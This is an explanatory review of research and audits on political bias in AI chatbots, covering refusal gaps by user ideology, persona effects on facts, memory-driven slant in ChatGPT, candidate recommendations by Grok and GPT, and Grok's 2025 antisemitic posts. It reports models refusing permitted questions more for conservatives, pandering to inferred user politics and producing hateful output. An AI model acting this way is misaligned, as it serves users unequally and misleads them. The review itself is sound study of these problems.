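The choice of models probably explains more of it. Bućan and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, while POLI-SHIFT used different, later models. Most of the open-weight models in POLI-SHIFT hardly ever refused the prompts that Haiku often refused.

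Refusal rates also depended on the questions, so a model's rate on one questionnaire is a poor guide to its rate on another. In the multiple-choice tests of wording and premises, Haiku answered at least 98% of prompts and Gemini 97%. On the plain survey questions, without a biography, Haiku answered 92% and Gemini 48%.

The type of frame may also matter. The POLI-SHIFT biographies gave Haiku no role, so Anthropic's default of keeping Claude's own opinions private still applied. Haiku may have followed that default too strictly by refusing even to pick a survey option. Researchers could test this by giving Haiku the same abortion questions with "You are a conservative" and with "I am a conservative".

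The models may have refused conservatives more often than liberals because post-training taught them to treat conservative cues as a sign of a risky conversation. The study cannot test this, but it is a more likely cause than reticence alone, which should affect both groups equally. Kabir and colleagues suggest missing concepts as a cause of refusals, but that would not explain the difference because every user got the same questions.

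### The companies' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a test of political bias. In *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair were for the same task but from opposing political sides, such as an essay for stricter gun laws and an essay against them. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade whether the two replies were equally thorough and engaged. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

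The test measures whether a model treats both sides equally, so two equally fierce pieces of propaganda would pass. This fits a rule that allows advocacy on request. Anthropic counted refusals separately, so a model that refuses both sides equally would not look helpful. The refusal rate was 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Opus 4.1.

OpenAI tested whether a model stays objective when the user's question is slanted. *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader model scored each reply on five axes:

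- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing without a good reason

OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias, but that figure is hard to interpret because most conversations aren't about politics. If 1% of replies were political, for example, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones.

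Each company wrote its own questions, chose the grader and published its own score. Two rivals scored higher than Claude on Anthropic's test, so the results are not obviously self-serving. Anthropic also released the test for others to run, and found that GPT-5, when used as the grader, mostly agreed with Claude. But if most models lean left, two of them could both rate a slanted pair of replies as balanced.

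Automated judges also have trouble with cautious writing. In POLI-SHIFT, pairs of judges agreed on which side of an issue a text took, or that it was in the middle, 70% to 78% of the time for open-weight models but only 40% to 58% for the three closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly test closed models of this kind.

Anthropic's pairs also vary the request but not the person making it. A model could write equally good essays for and against abortion rights and still refuse conservatives' questions about abortion more often than liberals'. To detect the difference that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found in Haiku, the test would need pairs in which a liberal and a conservative ask the same question.

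## Tests of whether an assigned ideology changes factual answers

The large developers mostly allow their models to argue one side on request, and a model can do this and still get its facts right. Researchers have to test its factual accuracy separately from its political positions to find out whether it does.

### Values, emphasis and falsehoods

Climate scientists agree that people have caused the recent warming. Their agreement doesn't settle how high a carbon tax (a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide released) should be, because that also depends on what people owe to later generations and how far the state should interfere in markets. A political role can change three parts of a model's answer:

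| Part of the answer | Playing a libertarian | Playing a green |
|---|---|---|
| Value judgement | People should decide for themselves how to live, so the tax should be zero or very low | We owe our grandchildren a stable climate, so the tax should be high |
| Choice of true facts | Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on energy | Heatwaves have become more frequent |
| Falsehood | The recent warming is natural | Scientists expect warming to wipe out humanity within 20 years |

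A user who assigns a model an ideology wants its value judgements to change, but a false statement is an error in any role. Emphasis is harder to assess, because a model can mislead with true statements. Suppose a carbon tax costs $400 a year for a household earning $20,000 and $1,200 for one earning $150,000. A model can write that the richer household pays three times as much, or that the poorer one pays 2.5 times as large a share of its income (2% against 0.8%). A reader who sees only one of these facts will get a lopsided idea of who bears the tax.

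If researchers only ask the model whether the tax is a good idea, they cannot tell the three changes apart. They would also need to list the facts its answer relies on and ask it factual questions with known answers while it is in the role.

### Reading evidence to suit the role

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, cite Dash and colleagues (2025) as showing a similar bias in models assigned traits such as a political affiliation.

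A constructed example with numbers shows how an experiment can detect it. A model playing a green sees these results from 210 regions and has to say whether they favour a carbon tax:

| | Emissions fell | Emissions rose |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with the tax | 120 | 40 |
| Regions without it | 45 | 5 |

Emissions fell in more of the regions with the tax, but only because the table contains more of those regions. They fell in 75% of the regions with the tax and 90% of those without, so the numbers count against it. A green who stops at 120 against 45 gets the welcome answer. If the researchers swap the row labels, the same numbers favour the tax, and now a libertarian has the motive to stop early. The size of the bias is

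$$M = A_{\text{welcome}} - A_{\text{unwelcome}},$$

where $A$ is the share of tables the model reads correctly when the right answer suits the role and when it doesn't. A persona that reads 90% of the welcome tables correctly and 60% of the unwelcome ones has an $M$ of 30 points. A persona that reads 60% of both correctly has an $M$ of zero. It reasons badly, but not in its own favour.

Early work found that assigning a persona can make a model reason less accurately. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), which included ChatGPT-3.5, models playing a physically disabled person scored 33% lower on average on reasoning tasks than models playing an able-bodied person, because they made false assumptions about disability. Personas don't seem to make models more accurate either. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) cites a paper by Zheng and colleagues (2024)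 which, according to its title, found that personas in system prompts do not improve performance. These findings come from models several generations old, and neither shows that a political role makes a model interpret evidence in favour of that role's side.

Pate and colleagues gave ten models, without personas, the materials from four American studies of motivated reasoning with 8,558 participants in total. In one study, participants read a summary of a 2007 energy law. When the researchers told them which party supported it and that they would have to justify their party affiliation, participants moved towards their party's position. For each model and study, Pate and colleagues correlated the model's average answers with people's across the versions of the materials. Models often declined to answer, which left 22 usable correlations. Only three were significantly positive, and the highest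 was 0.53.

This is not very surprising, because a cue that pulls a Republican towards Republican leaders relies on party loyalty, which a model with no party lacks. The studies also measured opinions on policies and ratings of arguments, not factual answers. If models do show motivated reasoning in a political role, the result suggests that the role causes it.

The human studies also give reason to be cautious about telling a persona to be accurate. In the energy study, researchers encouraged accuracy by asking people to justify their opinions, but this didn't change the opinions. In another study, about fracking and carbon nanotubes, accuracy prompts did help people resist politicised information. With a model, an instruction to be accurate might work by weakening the role. If the libertarian reads the table correctly but also stops opposing the tax, the model is no longer playing a libertarian.

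### Partisan roles and known facts

Kozlowski and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 360 claims they wrote about 12 disputed topics, such as election integrity, climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic. They expected liberals to endorse half of the claims and conservatives to endorse the other half. For each claim, the model answered a question of the form "Is it true that...?" ten times in its own words and once with a plain yes or no.

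Without a persona, the model tended to affirm the liberal claims and challenge the conservative ones. When the system prompt told it to respond as a conservative Republican, it still rarely denied that climate change is real. The probes also classified many of the conservative claims as untrue, even under that persona. On uncontroversial facts, the only marked change was in one type of probe, whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

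So even a small model given a one-line role has some factual limit. That limit is hard to locate because Kozlowski and colleagues labelled the claims by who would endorse them, not by whether they are true. Some, such as the claim of massive voter fraud in the 2020 election, are false. Others may be exaggerations, or questions on which the evidence is mixed. Marking each claim as true, false or open and tallying the existing answers again would show how often the role led the model to give a false answer.

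A model that refuses to deny climate change while playing an American conservative could also be role-playing well, since many American conservatives accept that the climate is changing. A model that denied it every time it played that role would be reproducing a stereotype.

Models can express false beliefs when assigned a more specific role. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) used models to stand in for 1,571 real people in the United States and South Korea who had taken surveys about misinformation. Each prompt described one respondent, including their demographics, attitudes such as political leaning or trust in science, and the people they talked to, with an instruction to answer only from this profile. The model then rated the accuracy of false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and indicated whether the respondent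 would share them.

The simulated answers roughly followed the distribution of the real ones and correlated modestly with individual respondents' answers. But the full profiles explained much more of the variation in believing and sharing the claims in the simulated data than in the human data, where they explained between 4% and 23%. The models gave too much weight to attitudes and habits and almost none to the respondent's social circle. A model playing someone who distrusts scientists is therefore likely to express belief in false claims more consistently than such people do.

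Differences in the prompts may explain why Choi's simulated respondents accepted falsehoods while Llama's conservative persona still accepted climate change. "Respond as an American conservative Republican" doesn't specify the character's views on the climate. A detailed profile, with an instruction to use nothing else, constrains the answers much more. The two experiments used different models and claims, though, so this is only a guess.

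The sources a model can search also affect its factual answers. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) describes a left-wing and a right-wing fact-checking bot, each restricted to its own set of websites, and their accuracy depended partly on those websites. A political chatbot may therefore get a fact wrong because of the sources its developer chose, even if its assigned ideology alone would not have changed the answer.

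Current commercial systems seem to hold firmly to well-established facts when a user reveals their politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports on 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. The simulated user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On climate change, five of the six systems held the same position for every user, and Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. All six adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the five were able to adapt but did not do so on climate change. However, the study did not assign the systems an ideology, and they might behave differently if a prompt told them to play a climate sceptic.

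### Correcting a fact without leaving the role

Suppose a model is playing a libertarian and the user asks, "Since the warming is natural, why should anyone pay a carbon tax?" The model could correct the premise in role by saying that people did cause the warming, but that it still opposes the tax because people harmed by pollution should sue the polluters. It could also drop the role to make the same correction, explaining that it is an AI and that the premise is wrong. Or it might accept the premise and build on it, or discuss taxes without mentioning what causes warming.

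Researchers need to score separately whether the model stayed in its assigned role and whether it corrected a false premise. Otherwise, a model playing a libertarian who accepts the science would count as having failed to keep the role.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that models can correct themselves in character. Their models played ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five invented characters from similar periods. Each conversation opened with the character asserting a belief of the time that is now known to be false, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light. The researchers then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

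Llama 3.3 70B defended the false claim only 14% of the time, even after extra training on sample answers in the character's voice. Personas set up with lighter methods, such as a system prompt, defended their claims even less often. The model often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character.

Some of this was a general willingness to back down. The same trained versions defended true claims only 65% of the time, though that is still far above the 14% for period falsehoods. The role also had some influence, because the models defended only 0.5% of the false claims that the character would have rejected. A more intensive method, which trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook, raised the defence of period falsehoods to 62%. A company that trained a political character into a model could therefore end up with one that defends false claims a prompted model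 would abandon.

How a model plays Darwin is an imperfect guide to how it will play a present-day partisan. Darwin could not have known what later physicists would find, so a model can have him accept the new evidence. Someone who denies today that humans are causing global warming has usually heard the evidence and rejected it, and "many experts disagree" is unlikely to persuade a character who distrusts experts. So political personas may defend false claims more often than the historical ones did.

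### False premises about political parties

The best figures on how often models correct a false political premise come from two German studies, neither of which assigned a persona. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) took the positions of four German parties from a voting advice tool and built the opposite positions into questions. One question was whether voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls within the European Union. The AfD in fact supports them. Llama 3 8B replied that many voters were angry about the party's opposition.

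*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025), by the same team, uses questions with more outlandish premises, such as that a politician had performed a magic show at a rival party's conference. Human readers sorted the replies by whether they rejected the premise, accepted it or were too vague to tell. The table leaves out the vague replies.

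| Model | False party position: rejected | False party position: accepted | Invented appearance: rejected | Invented appearance: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.1% | 41.4% | 84.1% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 15.6% | 50.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4% | 64.1% | 2.4% | 91.5% |

GPT-4o did much better with the invented appearances than with the false party positions, perhaps because it could infer that a leading Social Democrat was unlikely to speak at the Christian Democrats' conference. Rejecting a false party position required knowledge of the real one. The two small models accepted the stranger premises more often than the ordinary ones, so implausibility alone was not enough to make them reject a premise.

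Lack of knowledge explains only part of GPT-4o's failures. Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked it about each position directly six times, three times phrased so that the right answer was yes and three times so that it was no. Even when it got all six right, it rejected the false premise in all three replies to the loaded question only 53% of the time. The model also tended to agree, answering 89.5% of the direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes but only 63.6% when it was no.

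The results for different parties do not show a clear left-right bias. Where GPT-4o's knowledge of party positions was strong, it consistently rejected 57% of false premises about the AfD and 52% of those about the left-wing party Die Linke. The rates for the two centrist parties were lower. Where its knowledge was weak, it still rejected a quarter of the AfD premises every time. Lachenmaier and colleagues leave open whether this reflects a bias against the AfD or a tendency, learned from human writing, to challenge claims about controversial parties.

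These comparisons also don't test whether a model corrects one political side more than the other. A false claim that the AfD opposes border controls is about a right-wing party, but it doesn't appeal more to the right than to the left. That test would need falsehoods that one side would like to believe, matched with equally obvious ones that appeal to the other. All three models date from 2024, so their rates are weak evidence of how often today's models correct a false premise.

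### Which questions have settled answers

A model can only correct falsehoods fairly if its idea of what is true isn't slanted. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether training for truthfulness pushes models to the left. They studied reward models, which score text and which developers use in post-training to favour some answers over others. They trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, then had them score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

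In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score, and the gap usually grew with model size. Fulay and colleagues had removed the few overtly political training statements they found, so those can't explain the result. They also trained a much simpler model that used only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on one collection, written by other language models, but not on the other three, so differences in style seem to explain little of the result.

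The breakdown by topic makes it doubtful that the lean exists because left-wing statements contain more truth. The total lean on each topic is the overall coefficient plus that topic's coefficient. Left-leaning statements scored about 0.23 points higher on labour unions but only 0.07 points higher on climate change, and right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation (by 0.03) and the death penalty (by 0.15). If accuracy explained the lean, it should be strong on climate change, where one side more often disputes an established finding, and weak on unions, where people mostly disagree about values.

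GPT-3.5 wrote the paired statements, and it may have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual. Fulay and colleagues also tested only reward models, so a chatbot trained with one might not lean the same way. Their result is a reason to check a model's politics after training it to be truthful, but it isn't evidence of which political claims are true.

Researchers also differ on which topics they treat as settled. Timoneda treats climate change as a settled topic, on which a system should give every user the same answer. Kozlowski and colleagues class it as controversial and did not judge which claims were correct. A conservative persona that says humans cause warming would pass a test of accuracy but would score lower on a test of how closely it follows conservative positions.

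A question can reasonably be treated as settled if people who know the evidence agree on the answer regardless of their politics. By this standard, the cause of recent warming is settled, even though many voters dispute it, but the effect of a carbon tax on employment is not, because it depends on how the government designs the tax and spends the revenue. Applying this standard will sometimes mean correcting one side more than the other. The US order on ideological neutrality also requires truth-seeking, so a vendor whose model corrected Republican claims more often could meet that requirement while appearing to violate neutrality.

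### Whether a persona should correct its own side

The case for correcting a political persona's errors is strongest when people use the persona as a source of information. In the fact-checking study, 89% of liberals chose the left-wing bot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-wing one. If users pick a persona that shares their politics, most of the errors they hear will be ones they are least inclined to question. Anyone can also copy a false passage out of the conversation and pass it on as fact.

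The objection is that real people have false beliefs, and a portrayal that leaves those beliefs out is inaccurate. A climate sceptic who soon concedes the science is no use to a novelist who needs a convincing character, or to a teacher who wants students to practise answering sceptics. Researchers such as Choi and colleagues, who simulate how people respond to misinformation, would get useless data from a model that corrected every false claim.

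Much of the disagreement is about whether the role requires the false belief. Libertarianism doesn't require anyone to believe that the warming is natural, so a libertarian who accepts the science and opposes the tax is a faithful portrayal, and arguably a more persuasive one. If the prompt defines the character as a climate sceptic, however, the character has to hold the false belief, and correcting it in role would destroy the portrayal. A model can then write the speech as asked and add a note correcting it in its own voice afterwards. This works for an essay or a speech, but in a long spoken conversation with a persona, the note would interrupt the role every few minutes, and a label on the product might work better.

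There is little direct evidence on where a political role stops changing a model's factual answers. An experiment could locate the limit by making the role more explicit in steps. The model would answer the same set of questions in three roles: "a conservative", "a conservative who distrusts climate scientists" and "a conservative who is certain that the warming is natural". A parallel series would run from "a green" to "a green who is certain that approved genetically modified crops are poisonous". Each question would contain a false premise that suits the role, one that suits the other side, or none. Half of the prompts would include an instruction to be accurate.

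Readers would score whether the model stayed in the role, whether it corrected the premise, what it recommended and which facts it used. The researchers would then drop the role and repeat the factual questions to check that the model knew the answers. If current models deny that humans cause warming only at the last step, the falsehood came from the prompt. If the label "conservative" alone is enough to produce the denial, the model has added a falsehood that nobody asked for, based on a stereotype.

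## Audits and incidents in systems people use

Most of the experiments described so far used an API, which lets a program send text to a model directly. In the ChatGPT or Grok app, the company adds its own system prompt, gives the model tools such as web search, and may let it draw on the user's past conversations. Any of these can carry a political signal, and outsiders usually cannot see them.

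People bring political questions to these products. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they used chatbots for election information, and 40% of that group wanted help choosing how to vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia man who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it he usually votes Republican, but not for candidates from the Make America Great Again movement. ChatGPT offered to compare the candidates by his criteria, but said it shouldn't tell him how to vote.

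### The same questions with and without memory

ChatGPT's memory feature uses earlier conversations to tailor later replies, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. A remark about union dues in March could therefore act as a user cue in November. In the last four days before the November 2026 US midterms, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested whether this affects political answers.

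Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races who installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of whether memory had been on.

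ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the ratings with memory and $T_1$ and $T_2$ the ratings without it, one can write their measure as

$$E = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i,j} |P_i - T_j| \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\big(|P_1 - P_2| + |T_1 - T_2|\big).$$

Suppose two answers with memory score 1 and 2, and two without it score −1 and 0. Answers from different settings differ by 2 points on average, and answers from the same setting differ by 1, so memory accounts for 1 point of the difference.

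In the real data, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This shows that memory changed the slant of the answers, but not in which direction. In a separate comparison, turning memory on moved answers 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points, towards the user's own party.

An average this small can hide large changes. If memory moved one answer in twelve by a full point and left the rest unchanged, the average change would be 0.08. In one published example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote. The answer scored 0 without memory, but with memory it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

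The judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Princeton CITP found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and suggests that the slant came from what the answers emphasised.

The researchers warn that these preliminary results may change. The results also depend on AI judges. If a judge leans left in the same way on every answer, the lean largely cancels out when the researchers compare one user's answers with each other. Greater sensitivity to slant in one direction would not cancel out.

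### Why the shift is smaller than in experiments

If Democrats' and Republicans' answers each moved 0.08 points towards their own side, memory created a gap of about 0.17 points between them, or 3% of the length of the scale. The user biographies in POLI-SHIFT created gaps of 15% to 37% between liberals and conservatives. The scales measure different things, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

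Part of the explanation is that memory gives the model a weaker signal of the user's politics. The POLI-SHIFT biographies stated those politics just before the question, whereas a real chat history may contain mostly recipes and job applications. At the end of each session, participants asked ChatGPT what it knew about them, and it reported past conversations about politics, elections or government for 41%. If memory affected only those people, the answers they received moved by an average of 0.10 / 0.41 ≈ 0.24 standard deviations. That is still small, so a lack of political history can't fully explain the result.

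Princeton CITP notes that even with memory turned off, the model can often still see the user's full name, approximate location and usage data. The audit therefore measured only the effect of memory, and the combined effect of everything ChatGPT knows about a user could be larger.

The answer format also affects the size of the shift. A slight change in a model's leaning can move its answer a whole step when it has to pick an option, while in open text the same change might add one sentence about a candidate's record. OpenAI's rule against unrequested partisan answers probably limits the shift further.

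The choice of questions probably also contributes. Törnberg and Schimmel picked the survey questions that divide the parties most, while many of the Princeton questions were requests for information. Memory changed the slant of news answers more than the slant of other answers. Columbia Journalism Review had earlier pointed out that no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the presentation of news, and the audit begins to test this.

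The preprint *AI Pandering* (2026) tested a stronger signal, ideology revealed over several turns of conversation. It had language models play users who never stated their ideology but let it show while discussing immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. Both chatbots adapted to the ideology they could infer. Simulated users may reveal more than real ones, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

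### What changed after the vote

The Princeton team repeated the audit about a week after the election with 167 users from the same states. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that memory again changed the slant of answers, by 0.16 standard deviations. The shift towards the user's own party was 0.08, with a p-value of 0.07. This is weaker evidence than before the vote, but the estimate is close to the earlier 0.10, so it gives no reason to think the effect disappeared.

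Recommendations became much more common when users named a priority, such as affordable childcare, and asked which candidate they should have backed. Of the 616 replies, 34 (5.5%) picked one candidate as the better fit, and most of these favoured Democrats. Half of the recommendations came with memory on and half with it off, so personalisation does not explain the increase.

Before the vote, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. OpenAI may have had special election rules that expired, but the researchers also changed the questions to the past tense, so they cannot tell which change caused the drop. They could find out before the next election by asking "who should I vote for?" and "who should I have voted for?" on the same day.

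On news questions that the team asked in both rounds, ChatGPT's answers averaged −0.93 and −0.92, on the Democratic side of the scale. This slant was more than ten times the size of the shift that memory produced. Some of it may reflect the events in the news or the judges' own lean. Still, the slant most users saw on these questions probably came much more from ChatGPT's defaults than from their own history.

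A user who reads only one answer is unlikely to notice that memory has tilted it. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* argues that companies should let people choose a model's political slant openly instead of quietly tailoring its advice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2023 that personalisation was the solution because people disagree about what counts as neutral. But in a study by Dartmouth and Stanford researchers, a representative sample of 10,000 Americans preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their party.

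### Default answers in 30 words

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, written for the *Washington Post*, Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen of that study's questions to six models without a political frame. He used the developer interface with personalisation off and sorted the answers by hand into those that argued the left's side, the right's side or both. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments, as listed in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

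| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers, and Claude in the other 57%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions. If that was the number, Claude and Grok differ by a single answer.

Gab's Arya and xAI's Grok 4.3 both gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones, despite their companies' marketing. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises Arya as built on conservative principles. In March 2026, an xAI spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20, an earlier version, was the only "non-woke" AI (*Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*).

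The system prompt required answers of no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level and not in the first person. A balanced answer can fit within that limit. "Supporters say higher taxes on the wealthy would fund services and reduce inequality. Opponents say they would discourage investment and drive people away" is 23 words, and Gemini gave a similarly balanced answer nearly every time. But a model that would normally answer the question and then set out the objections might keep only the answer. The test may therefore overstate how one-sided some models are at their usual length, and part of the ranking may reflect how each model shortens its answers.

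Anthropic told the *Post* that Claude generally has more room for context when it discusses politics. Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the results. But Schaul asked every question five times and found the balance of arguments fairly stable, so chance is unlikely to explain the large differences. Asking the same questions with 30-word and 300-word limits would show how much the limit affected the results.

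A count of one-sided answers is also an imperfect measure of bias. The Decoder points out that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory, which counted as balance.

### Naming a candidate through the developer interface

The difference between an app and the model behind it was clearest in October 2026, when Convovo, a conversational-AI research and design company led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, compared Grok 4.7 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Convovo asked both models through the developer interface whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Both could search the web. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT named the Democrat in 97%. *Grok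 за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, notes that these figures include only answers that named a major-party candidate.

IBTimes UK reports that the two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races. This adds little to the other two percentages, which alone would limit agreement to between 5% and 11% if both models had named a major-party candidate in every race.

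When the team asked the ChatGPT and Grok apps the same direct question, both declined to recommend anyone. OpenAI said the developer interface does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The Princeton audit supports this claim, since ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate before the election. But other companies build products on the developer interface, and their users may not get the same protection. Parikh also said that simple prompts could get round the apps' safeguards and produce largely the same recommendations.

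Web search may have influenced the answers. Grok searched more for immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT searched more for health care and abortion. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers and material from X in 41%. GPT often used Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Search results become part of the model's input, so a partisan guide can act as a frame that the user never sees. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), campaign strategists are already publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use.

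Parikh reran 30 races at the request of the news site TechCrunch, with search off and the candidates' names in the prompt. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok chose three Democrats and declined 27 times. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights (the numbers set during training), while Grok's depends on what it finds when it searches.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is reasonable, because GPT chose Democrats about as often without search as with it. The evidence about Grok is much weaker. In the rerun without search, Grok chose a candidate in only three races, too few to tell which party it would favour without search. Those races may also have been unusual, since Parikh reports that in the main test Grok was more likely to choose a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal.

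Much of this still rests on Convovo's own account, and the same team carried out the rerun. Antipov also reports that, by Convovo's count, each request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens that the team could neither read nor change. Parikh thinks they may be hidden instructions, but nobody outside xAI has established what they contain or whether they affected the choices. If they are instructions, the researchers were not testing an unframed model even through the developer interface.

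### The Grok incident of July 2025

In July 2025 Grok's account on X, which replies to users who tag it, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended the bot's text replies and apologised a few days later. The company attributed the posts to a change in the code that supplied the bot's instructions, not to the underlying model. The change had restored some old instructions for about 16 hours.

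xAI blamed three of them in particular. They told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. The company said that it had identified these lines through experiments in which it removed parts of the instructions. It then deleted the old instructions and reworked the system. Press coverage had focused on a different line, which xAI had added to Grok's published system prompt shortly before the incident. That line told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and xAI removed it as well.

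None of the three instructions names an ideology. The one about tone makes the frame depend on what users post. It would require Grok to match the hatred in a hateful thread, though it would be harmless in one about gardening. According to xAI, the system prompt and the users' posts together produced the result.

Others blame the company's general approach more. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* attributes the episode to hasty changes Elon Musk pushed through. The Decoder attributes Grok's racist and antisemitic statements to xAI's neglect of safety guidelines, combined with users who prompted it for such statements. These explanations are compatible with xAI's, because a model with stronger safety training might have ignored the same three lines.

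If xAI's account is right, the incident shows that a few sentences in a system prompt can change what a deployed chatbot says to the public. It doesn't show how often this would happen, because users were trying to provoke extreme replies and shared the worst ones. The timing is weak evidence about the cause, because xAI removed the instructions, suspended replies and reworked the system at around the same time, and any of these could have stopped the posts. xAI's own experiments are better evidence, but outsiders would need the results, the full instructions and the original threads to check them.

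Instructions to be less "woke" evidently do not move every answer to ordinary political questions the same way. The *New York Times* gave Grok questions from an ideology survey and compared its answers over time. According to FlowingData's (2025) summary, by 11 July xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

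### Finding the cause from outside

Audits of products usually compare results that differ in several ways, whereas an experiment can change one sentence of a prompt and keep the rest the same. PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (November 2025) collected screenshots in which Grok recommended Democrats, while Convovo found a strong Republican preference eleven months later. PJ Media is a conservative outlet and its examples are anecdotes. But even if both results are accurate, the model version, the interface, the wording and the available search results could all have changed between the two.

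*MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes a team that asked a dozen models 12,000 questions almost daily during the 2024 US campaign. The traits that the models associated with the candidates shifted over time. Daily measurements can show when an answer changed, but if the company replaced the model and its system prompt on the same day, they can't show which replacement caused the change.

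The Princeton audit is the best-controlled piece of this field evidence because the same person asked the same question with memory on and off. The difference can be attributed to memory, but not to any particular detail ChatGPT had stored. An account may hold a user's job, religion, home town and opinion of the president, and any of these could have changed the answer.

Researchers could narrow this down with new accounts. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used political personas to test ChatGPT's memory and its custom instructions, a setting in which users describe themselves. A larger version could give hundreds of accounts the same harmless history and then add one remark at random, such as a stated party, a church visit or a comment about a gym. Researchers would ask the same election questions from every account in the app, then send each account's history and the questions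 through the developer interface on the same day. If the remark changed answers only in the app, the cause would be something the company adds there. To identify it, researchers would still need the company to disclose its system prompt and what it takes from memory.
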